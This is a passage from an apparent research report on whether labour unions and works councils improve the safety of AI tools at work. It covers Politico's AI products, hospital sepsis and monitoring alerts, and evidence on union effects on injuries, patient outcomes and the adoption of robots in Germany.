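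The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had given no notice of either product and no chance to bargain over them. He also found that Live Summaries had run in the most prominent part of the homepage without human editing, and that Report-Builder's output contained "glaring errors". He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". The public account of the ruling comes mainly from the union, but management did not contest it. Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract (statement printed in full in Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

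The ruling did not itself remove either tool. After months of negotiation over a remedy, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. That was 21 months after Live Summaries first appeared and 14 months after Report-Builder launched. Any bad summaries published during the convention had reached readers 15 months before the arbitrator ruled. The notice clause was supposed to prevent this by giving the union 60 days to raise problems before a launch, but Politico broke it twice.

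The contract probably ended Report-Builder, since Politico was defending the product in 2025, its subscribers wanted it, and its parent company, Axel Springer, was pressing staff to use AI in all areas of work. The contract's role in ending Live Summaries is less certain, because that tool covered single events and may have lapsed by itself. The oversight clause also made the Politico dispute more of a safety case than the McClatchy grievances, which concern late notice. Launching an accurate tool without notice would still have broken Politico's contract, but the lack of an editor mattered because the tools made errors.

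Whether readers are better off depends on how good Report-Builder would have become. The remedy is permanent regardless of the tool's accuracy, so subscribers would not get the tool back if its errors stopped. Having an editor review each report before subscribers saw it would have met the contract, but the reports would no longer have been instant. In November 2026 Politico began letting a small group of energy subscribers reach its reporting from inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot as a test, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. Another company's assistant then summarises the reporting, and a Politico editor is unlikely to read each answer before the subscriber does.

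Journalists without a ruling in their favour have weaker means of stopping an AI tool. In October 2026, union members at the Akron Beacon Journal and the Record-Courier in Ohio withheld their bylines to protest an AI tool from their owner, USA TODAY Co., formerly Gannett, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026). Withholding a byline alerts readers to a problem, but the company can keep using the tool without the reporter's name.

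### The BioButton

In 2023 UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, introduced the BioButton on its bone marrow transplant unit. This small silicone sensor sticks to a patient's chest and continuously tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital called it "transformational". Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives both the nurses' and the hospital's accounts of what followed.

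Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit and a representative of the California Nurses Association, used a right in the union's contract to request a formal discussion with management before the rollout. The nurses wanted to know how well the device worked on different body types and how fast they would have to respond to its alerts. Beebe says managers had few clear answers. Managers told the nurses that the device could help with early detection of bleeding in the brain, a particular risk for these patients. Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, which the sensor does not measure, and that changes in heart rate and breathing come late.

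The hospital went ahead with the BioButton. Beebe says its alerts were vague, reporting that a vital sign had changed without giving specifics, and that many led nowhere. After about a year, UC Davis stopped using the device. Beebe says the hospital found that nurses noticed the sickest patients deteriorating much sooner than the sensor did. The hospital says it ran the BioButton alongside its existing monitors and decided against it because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

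Both sides agree that the device added little, but they differ over who should get the credit for its withdrawal. The meeting did not stop the rollout, and neither account suggests that the union forced the withdrawal. The nurses' objections may still have mattered, since a hospital warned that an alarm will be useless has a reason to compare it with what the staff already do. But a careful hospital without a union might have run the same comparison. This is the kind of reversible trial that Gans's model supports. Neither side reports that the BioButton injured anyone, but for a year it sent nurses to beds for no reason on a unit where patients are very ill.

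### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment is very important. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, sells a model that calculates a sepsis risk score from the record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Many hospitals adopted it before anyone outside Epic had published a large test of it.

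In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%. The researchers measured how well the scores separated patients with sepsis from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation.

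At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already caught many of those cases. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert is supposed to help.

On a ward with 100 admissions, these rates mean that about 18 patients set off an alert and two of them have sepsis, while four or five others with sepsis set off no alert. A nurse would notice the 16 false alarms because each one interrupts the shift, but the missed cases are harder to notice because nothing marks them. Frontline staff can therefore report false alarms more reliably than missed cases, which are the more dangerous fault. Only researchers with access to every patient's records were able to count both.

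According to Scientific American, Epic says that studies in clinical settings have found the model improved outcomes, and that it has released a second version that performs better. A randomised trial of the original model, reported by Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues in 2022, gives some support to the first claim. It included 598 patients in the emergency department of a hospital system in Cleveland. When doctors and a pharmacist could see the alert, patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under usual care, and they spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. Part of the benefit may have come from giving a pharmacist the job of acting on the alert.

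A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays and found that the original model did worse when it was tested on predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. Its score on the same scale fell from 0.62 to 0.47, so it was no better than chance when a warning would have been most useful. The model had apparently been relying on signs in the record that doctors were already worried, such as an order for a blood test.

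Nurses complained about sepsis alerts, publicly and through their unions, but the figures that damaged the reputation of Epic's sepsis model came from academic researchers. Epic revised the model instead of withdrawing it.

### Nurses who disagreed with an alert

Individual workers can also refuse to act on a particular AI alert. Adam Hart, an emergency nurse at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, and the nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. Hart was told to do it anyway and refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raises blood pressure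 without adding fluid.

This is one person's account, and the hospital declined to comment. It illustrates why a right to override might matter, but the software may not have been wrong, since the woman could have had sepsis as well as failing kidneys. If Hart is right, the error was in a protocol that treated the warning as an order without anyone checking the patient's kidneys. Hart does not describe using a contract right, and the dispute ended when a doctor intervened.

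Beebe, by contrast, complied in a similar disagreement at UC Davis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarised Wall Street Journal reporting. An alert had flagged one of Beebe's leukaemia patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure that the leukaemia explained the readings, but believed that overriding the alert required a doctor's approval and that a wrong call could lead to discipline. So Beebe drew blood, at some risk of infection to the patient, and the test was negative. UC Davis said that the protocol was recommended, not compulsory, and that it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care.

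One negative test does not make the alert a bad one, since a useful alarm for a deadly condition will be wrong fairly often. The disagreement between the hospital and its nurses over whether they can refuse matters more, because a freedom that nurses don't believe they have has little effect on patients. A written right to override, like the one Montefiore's nurses won, would at least make the rule clear.

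Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, and says that staff must check every one. Kaiser says that it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. If Mitchell's estimate is right, those alerts are far better than the sepsis alerts in the Michigan study, where seven in eight were false. Mitchell thinks the false alerts take time from patients already known to be at high risk, and they may. But an alert that is right half the time could easily be worth checking. The nurse who checks it isn't well placed to judge that, because it depends on what happens to patients whom the alerts lead other nurses to reach earlier.

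### What the nurses' surveys can establish

National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed its members about such conflicts between 18 January and 4 March 2024, and over 2,300 responded. Sixty percent disagreed that they trusted their employer to introduce AI "with patient safety as the first priority". Half said their employer used software to work out how ill each patient was and how many hours of nursing the patient would need, and 69% of those nurses said the software's measurement did not match their own assessment. About 12% worked with computer-generated handoffs, the reports that one nurse passes to the next at a change of shift, and 48% of those nurses said the reports did not match their assessment.

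The 69% is a share of nurses, not of assessments, so it isn't an error rate. It could include both nurses who disagreed with the software once a month and nurses who disagreed with it about every patient. The survey also didn't check the nurses' or the software's judgements against what happened to the patients, so it can't show which was right. The respondents are about 1% of a union with 225,000 members, and the union's announcement doesn't describe how it chose them. Members who had clashed with a system had more reason to answer. The union used the results to call for an immediate pause on AI in health care, and a finding that software understates the need for nurses also supports its campaign for more nurses per patient. The nurses may still be right, but the survey can't show whether the software misjudges most patients or only a few.

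The survey is better evidence about rules, because nurses deal with them directly. In facilities that use scores to predict a patient's outcome or risk of complications, 40% of nurses said they could not modify the score to reflect their judgement. In an earlier survey of 1,042 nurses by the same union, 24% said that AI had steered them towards choices that were bad for patients in their clinical judgement. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% could override the system, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. That is a small group, and a hospital may describe the same rule differently, as Beebe's dispute with UC Davis shows.

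The union's standard is much stricter than a right to override. According to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, the union wants hospitals to discontinue at once any AI tool that has not been proven safe and equitable, and few if any current tools would qualify. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, notes that the union does not rule out AI that helps its members, and traces its suspicion to the electronic records that Kaiser introduced in 2004. Still, a rule that removes nearly every tool is not selective, and it would have stopped useful tools along with Epic's sepsis model.

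### A tool nurses doubted that saved lives

One of those useful tools is CONCERN, a warning system that researchers at Columbia University developed. Nurses who are uneasy about a patient tend to check on them more often and write notes such as "seems off", and the researchers found that these behaviours strongly predicted deterioration. CONCERN uses this activity to rate each patient as high risk, at risk or no risk, and the whole care team can see the rating. Nurses at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston hesitated to use CONCERN when the hospital introduced it, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Managers reassured them that it was meant to support their judgement, and early results suggested that it gave warning 5 to 26 hours sooner than traditional methods.

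Sarah Rossetti, Patricia Dykes and colleagues then tested CONCERN in a year-long randomised trial, published in 2025 as *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. They assigned 74 hospital units either to use it or carry on as usual, and followed 60,893 hospital stays. Patients on the units with CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of dying at any given time in their stay, and their stays were about a tenth shorter. These patients were also 24.9% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, which fits the idea that staff were acting on warnings they would otherwise have missed or received too late.

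That effect is large, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for any harm described in this section. If the nurses' early doubts had led them to refuse to use CONCERN, some patients who survived would have died. The union's standard of proof before use would have had the same result, because CONCERN had not been tested in a trial when it arrived in Boston, and the researchers could not have run the trial without using it on wards. An exception for controlled trials would remove that problem.

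The nurses' hesitation was not organised resistance, though, and it gave way after some reassurance. No union kept CONCERN out. A documented case of a union blocking a tool that later proved to save lives would be stronger evidence against resistance, but such cases are bound to be rare, because a hospital that never uses a tool collects no results from it. The same applies to newsrooms, so nobody will find out how accurate Politico's Report-Builder would have been by 2027.

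The evidence that ignoring a good alert harms patients is weaker. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a sepsis alert called TREWS in 590,736 patients at five hospitals. It flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they had received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than when nobody did. The comparison was not randomised, and staff may have responded faster to patients who were easier to save. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who led the work and founded a company that sells the system, told Scientific American that staff will not use a tool that disrupts their work or that they cannot understand. If she is right, some useful alerts will go unused even without organised opposition.

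Nurses are more willing to use tools that other nurses propose. At Mount Sinai in New York, a wound-care nurse proposed software that predicts which patients will get bedsores. Robbie Freeman, the hospital's chief digital transformation officer and a former nurse, says that many staff use it, partly because that nurse trains colleagues in it. Sofiya, an AI agent that phones heart patients before a procedure, has been less well received there. The unit's director says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months, but a nurse with 37 years at the hospital testified to the City Council that nurses must still check its work. It isn't clear whether the 200 hours account for the time spent checking.

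### Who held the evidence

| System | Who could see that it was failing | What happened | What the contract added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live Summaries | Any journalist reading the homepage | Politico agreed not to revive it, 21 months after first use | A breach that an arbitrator could rule on |
| Report-Builder | Journalists who queried it | Politico agreed to close it, 14 months after launch | The same |
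| BioButton | Nurses on the unit, and the hospital's pilot | The hospital dropped it after about a year | A meeting before rollout |
| Epic's sepsis model | Nurses, for false alarms; researchers, for missed cases | Epic released a second version | Nothing that is documented |

In all four cases, the decisive evidence emerged after the system was in use. The UC Davis nurses asked good questions before the rollout, but they were making predictions, and the hospital learned the answers only from the pilot. A notice clause would therefore be more effective if it came with a trial and a date for both sides to review the results.

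Journalists had an advantage over nurses because the AI's output was text they could read. Politico's staff printed it out and taped it to the office wall. Journalists also knew the subject well enough to spot a mistake at once. A nurse can spot mistakes about one patient, and often does it well. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at Berkeley, points out that software reading the medical record has no information about how a patient walks or answers questions. But judging whether an alert is worth having requires the records of thousands of patients, which the hospital controls.

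Some workers have evidence that a system is failing, but nobody is obliged to act on it. The Welsh branch of the TUC, the British union federation, interviewed a civil servant who said that a newly automated payment system had a fault rate of 19%, against 3% for payments that staff entered by hand. At a heavy industry site, staff told the researchers that a semi-automated system for reporting near misses was so complicated that it put people off. They had criticised it "over and over again" at the site's health and safety committee, and feared that incidents were going unreported. Nobody has checked these individual accounts, but if the second is accurate, a system meant to prevent accidents was keeping incidents from being reported, and the safety committee could not get it changed.

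Politico's contract gave the journalists a remedy for errors they already knew about. Nurses, by contrast, can sometimes refuse an alert but can rarely prove that it is a bad one. A contract clause giving their union access to the hospital's alert logs would help them more than another meeting. With a month of logs and diagnoses, staff could count the false alerts. Counting the missed cases would require reviewing the record of every patient who developed sepsis, as the Michigan researchers did. To protect patients' privacy, a hospital might reasonably want its own analysts to do that and share the totals.

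## Do unionised workplaces have better safety records?

Researchers have barely begun to measure how unions affect the safety of AI systems. The closest evidence is on how often workers get hurt and how patients fare when nurses unionise or strike. This evidence is hard to interpret mainly because unions do not form at random. Workers in dangerous workplaces have more reason to unionise, which can make unions look harmful. Employers who neglect safety may also be good at keeping unions out, which can make unions look better than they are.

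### Coal mines

*Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) compares the injuries and deaths that union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States reported per hour worked. It covers 2,645 mines between 1993 and 2010 and adjusts for differences such as size, age, productivity, region and past safety penalties.

| Type of injury | Examples | Rate at union mines |
|---|---|---|
| Non-traumatic | Repetitive strain | 35% higher |
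| All reported injuries | | 15% higher |
| Traumatic | Fractures, burns, amputations | 24% lower |
| Deaths | | 65% lower |

The estimates for serious harm are imprecise. The plausible range is 14% to 32% for traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% for deaths, of which there were only 353 in 18 years.

Union mines recorded higher rates of the injuries that are easiest to leave unreported and lower rates of those that are hardest to hide, such as deaths. Morantz therefore suspects that reporting differs. A non-union miner who fears reprisals may keep quiet about a sore back. The same problem would affect any count of AI errors. A hospital with a strong union might log more faults than its neighbour because its nurses feel safe reporting them.

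Morantz could not observe how dangerous each mine was to begin with, or the age, experience and pay of its miners. Ideally she would have followed the same mines before and after they gained or lost a union, but only about 6% changed status, and roughly half of those went through a major disruption around the same time. She thinks dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, in which case her figures understate the safety benefit of unions, but she concedes that the opposite is possible.

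The reduction in traumatic injuries appeared only in the larger half of mines. Morantz suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to run an active safety committee or to accompany government inspectors on every visit. A newsroom union with 25 members may likewise never have the capacity to use an AI clause well. The reduction was small before 1999 and exceeded 30% afterwards. Most studies of the 1970s and 1980s had found no benefit. The miners' union may have needed decades after the federal safety law of 1969 to learn the regulator's procedures and build its own safety programme. If so, it is too early to judge the AI clauses that unions won in the past few years.

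### Right-to-work laws

American right-to-work laws ban contracts that make union membership or payments a condition of employment, and they tend to shrink unions. *Does 'right to work' imperil the right to health?* (Zoorob, 2018) used these laws to estimate how unions affect deaths at work in all 50 states from 1992 to 2016. In states that adopted such a law, union membership fell by about 2.9 percentage points, and the rate of deaths at work rose by about 14% relative to other states. Each percentage point of lost union membership was therefore associated with a rise of about 5% in the rate of deaths at work.

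That calculation assumes that the laws affect deaths only by weakening unions. Wunderly, in *Does Right to Work Hinder Your Right to Safety?*, objects that the laws may also attract riskier firms or change the mix of industries and firm sizes. Zoorob adjusted for the share of workers in three dangerous industry groups, but that would not account for a careless building firm replacing a careful one. The estimate also depends on few states, since only five adopted a law during the period.

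Wunderly estimates that, for 1992 to 2018, the laws raised the rate of fatal injuries by 11.9%. But reported non-fatal injuries fell by 8.0%, and those serious enough to require days off work fell by 13.9%. A law that made work safer would be unlikely to raise deaths, so Wunderly argues that safety got worse and that firms reported fewer injuries or discouraged workers from reporting them. Both studies use the same federal count of deaths and mostly the same states, so the second does little to rule out the possibility that the first study's result was a coincidence.

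### Workplaces where a union barely won

Close union elections offer a fairer comparison, because a workplace where 51% voted for a union probably resembles one where 49% did, apart from the result. *Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) used this method and found no detectable effect of unions on the average accident rate. Rates did fall among workplaces that were already fairly safe, with fewer than two cases a year per 100 full-time workers, and most clearly in manufacturing and in larger groups of workers. The results for the most dangerous workplaces were inconclusive.

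This is the strongest evidence against a general union safety effect, but it may miss a real one because accident counts depend on reporting. If a union prevents some injuries and also gets more of the rest recorded, the average count may not change.

Sojourner and Yang (2022), in *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, used close union elections to estimate how unions affect enforcement by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal workplace safety inspector. The study covered 31,052 workplaces that held elections between 1985 and 2009. Where the union won, the share of inspections attended by union representatives was about 7 percentage points higher. OSHA also inspected more often, cited more violations and imposed larger penalties. Before the elections, worker representatives attended only 2% of inspections, although workers without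 a union already had the right to send one.

One check of the method failed because the number of elections jumped at the 50% mark, which suggests that some employers or unions had influenced very close results. But workplaces on either side of the mark looked alike beforehand, and Sojourner and Yang also adjusted for each workplace's earlier record. More recorded violations don't prove that fewer people got hurt, and the agency's injury data were too patchy to settle the question.

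Coal mining may differ from other industries because its federal regulator inspects far more intensively than OSHA does. The workplaces Sojourner and Yang studied averaged about three inspections a year per 100 sites. A union can call an inspector and walk round with them, but this does little good where inspectors seldom come.

### Patients in unionised hospitals

Unlike injury studies, hospital studies can show whether unions protect people other than their members, because they measure what happens to patients. Ash and Seago (2004), in *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality*, compared hospitals in California and found that death rates among heart-attack patients were 5.5% lower where nurses had a union, after adjusting for differences between patients and hospitals. An earlier version, *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, put the difference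 at 0.8 percentage points, against an average death rate of 14.6%. The result held up when they tested for hidden differences between the two groups of hospitals. But the study did not follow hospitals over time, so it could not show whether a hospital improved after its nurses organised.

In *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes* (2016), Dube, Kaplan and Thompson compared 39 California hospitals where nurses voted for a union with 11 where the vote failed, following them from 1996 to 2005. To avoid picking favourable results, they took 13 outcomes from an earlier study of harms that depend on nursing, such as pneumonia caught in hospital and pressure ulcers. Hospitals that unionised did better on 12 of the 13. The average improvement was modest, at about 6% of the normal variation in outcomes (one standard deviation). Some individual harms, including lung failure and disorders such as delusions,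 fell by much more.

The main doubt is whether the hospitals would have improved without a union. Dube and colleagues found that nurses tended to seek one when outcomes were declining, and such declines may reverse by themselves. Comparing hospitals where the vote succeeded with those where it failed helps, because the two groups had followed similar trends, but the comparison group has only 11 hospitals. The largest improvement came in the year of the vote, which is consistent with a real effect but surprisingly fast. Only about half of newly certified American unions sign a first contract, and bargaining takes time, so contract clauses can't explain much of that gain. Nurses may have begun speaking up sooner, or managers may have become more careful.

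A 2012 study by Sojourner and colleagues, however, found that unions had no effect on the quality of care in nursing homes. It compared homes where unions narrowly won elections with homes where they narrowly lost. Dube and colleagues point out that hospital nurses do different work and care for sicker patients. An AI clause that helps in intensive care may similarly do nothing in a care home.

### Patients during strikes

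A strike is the most powerful action a union can take, and in hospitals it can kill patients. Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, studied nurses' strikes in New York State over two decades. Patients admitted during a strike were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

Gruber and Kleiner's 2010 working paper gives more detail and slightly higher estimates. It identifies 50 strikes at 43 hospitals between 1983 and 2004, and compares patients admitted during a strike with patients admitted to the same hospital at other times and to other hospitals in the region. Normally 1.86% of patients died within ten days of admission, and a strike added about 0.36 percentage points. For the 38,228 patients admitted during the strikes, that increase amounts to about 138 extra deaths, or just under three per strike.

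Gruber and Kleiner found no meaningful change in patients' age, illness or income during strikes, which suggests that the extra deaths did not occur because hospitals admitted only the sickest people. They also found no sign that death rates were rising before strikes began. Patients who needed the most nursing did worst. The study counts only deaths in hospital, so some of the patients who died may otherwise have died soon after going home.

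In the 13 strikes where news reports showed that a hospital had hired replacement nurses, admissions held steady but the death rate rose by about as much as in the other strikes. After a 17-day strike at Central Suffolk Hospital on Long Island in 1999, a hospital spokeswoman conceded that working with replacements was not like working with "people who have worked here for five or ten years". The temporary nurses New York hospitals hired in 2026 may therefore not have kept patients as safe as the regular staff would have. Replacement agencies may have improved since 2004, but *What happens when nurses go on strike?*, a news report on the 2026 strike, still relied on Gruber and Kleiner's figures. A new estimate would need dated patient records, which researchers could use only with a state board's approval.

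Strikes take up a tiny fraction of a unionised hospital's time, as Dube and colleagues note, so these deaths have to be weighed against any benefit the rest of the time. On Ash and Seago's estimate, a unionised hospital would need to treat about 350 heart-attack patients to prevent as many deaths as an average strike causes. This is a rough comparison between two states, and it assumes that the union caused the lower death rate. Gruber and Kleiner themselves say strikes may lead to long-term improvements.

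The comparison is less favourable for AI clauses alone. If an average strike were only about AI, the clause it won would have to prevent about three deaths at that hospital before patients benefited overall. Strikes usually have several aims, and most of those in the study were about wages, so it would be unfair to attribute all of the deaths to the clause. But a union that can win the same clause without striking avoids that risk to patients.

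### Do the mechanisms work on AI?

Unions could make workplaces safer in several ways, all of which work best when workers can see the hazard and are the ones it would hurt. AI errors often harm other people, and some are too rare or too well hidden for one worker to notice.

Without a union contract, most American workers can lose their jobs for almost any reason. Union contracts usually require the employer to show cause, which makes it safer for workers to report a fault. Unions may also make employers more honest about injuries. Certain businesses are legally required to send OSHA a summary of their injuries. According to researchers writing in The American Prospect (2023), employers routinely break this law without consequence, but unions improve compliance.

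This protection should carry over well to AI errors that workers can see, such as invented quotations and false alarms. It can't help nurses report patients whom a sepsis alert silently missed. The hospital's analysts and the software company's engineers might know about these hidden errors, but they are much less likely to have a union. The same is true at companies building the most powerful models, where a few employees may know about a dangerous test result that nobody outside the company could discover.

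**Inspections with worker representatives.** Miners know where the roof is loose, and an inspector has the power to act on what they report. In a hospital, an OSHA inspector's job is to protect staff, not to check whether an alert misses patients. The union's knowledge is therefore useful only if another regulator will act on it, which is what the Kaiser therapists sought when they complained to the state. Even then, walking through the ward would show little, because an inspector can't see the sepsis cases an alert missed as easily as a missing machine guard.

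American law lets workers refuse a task only in narrow circumstances. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if they have no reasonable alternative and no time to get an inspection. Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a mesh screen high above a factory floor, days after a colleague fell through it and died. Union contracts can go further. Morantz describes an agreement that let mine safety committees shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases.

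The rule the Court upheld concerns danger to the worker, so it would not protect a nurse who refused to follow an alert because it endangered a patient. A right to override, such as the one at Montefiore, fills part of that gap. But a patient may die if nurses ignore a correct warning, as the trial of CONCERN suggests, whereas the company loses coal if miners close a safe section. A right to stop work can therefore be broad in a mine, but a right to override needs some check on how often the overrides are right.

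Economists have long argued that unions reduce turnover by giving workers a way to complain other than quitting. Lower turnover may make workplaces safer because experienced staff notice when something is off, and the failure of replacement nurses to prevent deaths suggests that knowing a particular hospital matters. A nurse who knows the unit may also catch a bad recommendation from AI software before it harms anyone. But this only works if a worker can check the system's output before it affects someone, which may not be the case when software rejects an insurance claim.

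The hardest case for the claim that unions improve safety is harm to people whom workers never meet. Gruber and Kleiner cite a study by Alan Krueger and Alexandre Mas of a tyre plant during a long dispute in the mid-1990s. Tyres made there in those years were ten times as likely to be defective, and the increase was largest when replacement workers and returning strikers worked side by side. The lower death rates in unionised hospitals, if unions caused them, are the best evidence that unions can protect people outside the workforce, but nurses work directly with their patients.

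Unions sometimes trade safety for higher pay. Wunderly cites interviews from the 1980s in which workers described unions doing this, although unionised workplaces generally comply better with safety rules. Members who accept such a trade bear the risk themselves, but when a union gives up a clause on a chatbot's accuracy in return for a raise, the risk falls on customers, who have no vote on the contract.

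## Do unions and works councils slow the adoption of new technology?

Most statistical studies of whether unions and works councils slow the adoption of new technology come from Europe and cover robots and data software. They mostly find that workplaces with a union or works council adopt new technology about as often as similar workplaces without one, or slightly more often. Older American research found that unionised firms invested less. There are surveys on AI, but no good estimate yet of how worker representation affects its adoption.

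Because these studies count all systems together, they can show roughly how many systems worker representation blocks, but not whether those systems were harmful or useful. If representation blocks few systems, it sacrifices few benefits but also prevents little harm, unless workers' representatives influence which systems the employer buys and how staff use them.

### Why unions might slow investment or speed it up

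Economists who expect unions to slow investment usually point to the hold-up problem. A firm has to pay for a factory before anyone works in it. After that, workers can threaten to strike unless they get a share of the return, and the firm can't undo the purchase. A firm that expects this invests less in the first place. In the model that Presidente (2022) sets out in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, the wage that workers can win is

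w = β·[y − c·(1−σ)]

Here y is the value of the output, c is the cost of the equipment, β is the workers' bargaining power (between 0 and 1), and σ is the share of the equipment's cost that the firm would lose if production stopped.

Suppose the equipment costs 100, the output is worth 150 and β is 0.5. If the firm can recover the full cost by selling the equipment, σ is 0, wages come to 25 and the firm keeps 25. If the equipment is worthless to anyone else, σ is 1 and wages rise to 75. The firm would then lose 25, so it doesn't invest, even though the investment would have created a surplus of 50.

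Hold-up should matter less for much AI software. A hospital that rents an alert system by the year, for example, can cancel it, although the money spent connecting the system to its records is harder to recover. Consultation can also slow adoption because it takes time.

The same bargaining power could instead speed up the kind of automation workers fear most, machines that replace them entirely. Strong unions can strike and win raises, which gives firms more reason to buy such machines. In Presidente's model, stronger unions lead to more robots but less of the equipment that needs people to run it.

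Representation may also change which machines a firm buys. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term "so-so" for automation that displaces workers while barely raising productivity. Suppose a worker costs a firm 50,000 euros a year and a machine does the same work for 48,000. The firm saves 2,000, but the worker may lose far more while looking for another job. Representatives who can make dismissals slow or expensive shift part of that loss to the firm. If keeping or retraining the worker costs the firm the equivalent of 5,000 a year, the 48,000-euro machine no longer saves money, but one that does the work for 30,000 still does.

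This filter removes machines that save little money, which aren't necessarily the ones with high error rates. A chatbot that costs almost nothing to run and often misinforms customers would pass it easily, because the customers, not the company, bear the consequences of its mistakes.

Representation could also make a technology work better. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, point out that frontline workers may not share what they know about how production really works if they fear the firm will use the information to cut jobs. Workers with some protection can share it more safely, and may also get more training.

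### What a German works council can do

Germany is a good place to test these ideas because some of its workplaces have works councils and others do not. Staff may elect a council in any workplace with at least five permanent employees, but they have to take the initiative. *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) reports that only 9% of eligible workplaces had one in 2016. Most large workplaces have one, so councils still covered 43% of employees in western Germany and 34% in the east.

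Employers must consult the council about new technology and need its agreement on matters such as working hours. Councils can also oppose dismissals, hirings and transfers, and only a labour court can overrule them, as Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker explain in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (2025). They have no right to call strikes or bargain directly over wages, although they can influence workers' pay grades. The hold-up problem should therefore be weaker with a works council than with an American union.

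Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives German works councils their most important power over AI. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices that monitor workers' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Genz and colleagues argue that this amounts to a veto over digital technology, because connected machines inevitably collect data about their users. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides, so a council can delay a system and attach conditions but can't always keep it out.

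This right applies to systems that monitor employees, however accurate those systems are. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT, because they used private accounts in a web browser and the employer received no data about them. The same law would give a council a say over a very accurate system that logged every keystroke. When an employer needs a council's consent, the council can ask for accuracy tests in return, but the law doesn't require it to.

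### German plants that bought robots

Findeisen and colleagues linked an annual survey of about 15,000 German workplaces, which asked about robots in 2019, to social security records of each worker's employer and pay. They then looked at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018.

For each production worker who had been at such a plant for at least two years, they looked for a similar worker at a plant without robots. Matched workers had the same sex, type of contract, broad occupation and industry, and similar pay and experience. Their workplaces were of similar size, and either both had a works council or neither did. The resulting sample had 17,721 workers in 718 plants.

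Findeisen and colleagues followed the twins from four years before the robots arrived until three years afterwards. If the twins' careers ran in parallel and then diverged once the robots arrived, the divergence is an estimate of the robots' effect. The researchers estimated this effect separately for plants with and without councils. The difference between the two results is an estimate of how much councils changed the effect.

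Three years after the robots arrived, about 12% of production workers had left their original plant. At plants with a council, workers whose employer had adopted robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to have stayed than matched workers whose employer had not. At plants without a council, robots did not make workers more likely to stay, and they reduced workers' chance of having a job anywhere by about 1 point. Councils helped workers aged 55 and over most, raising their chance of being employed by about 2 points. Councils also prevented wage cuts of roughly 3.5% among workers in routine manual jobs.

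Works councils were linked to higher retention only where job seekers were plentiful relative to vacancies. Where workers were hard to replace, firms kept them whether or not they had a council.

The study also compared robot-adopting plants with and without works councils, controlling for size, industry, age and the share of highly skilled staff. The table shows the differences.

| Difference at plants with a council | Before adoption | Around adoption | After adoption |
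|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers who received training in a year | +5 points | +15 points | +7 points |
| Output per worker (value added) | +12% | +16% | +30% |
| New hires in the first half of the year | −3.4 | −7.2 | −3.7 |

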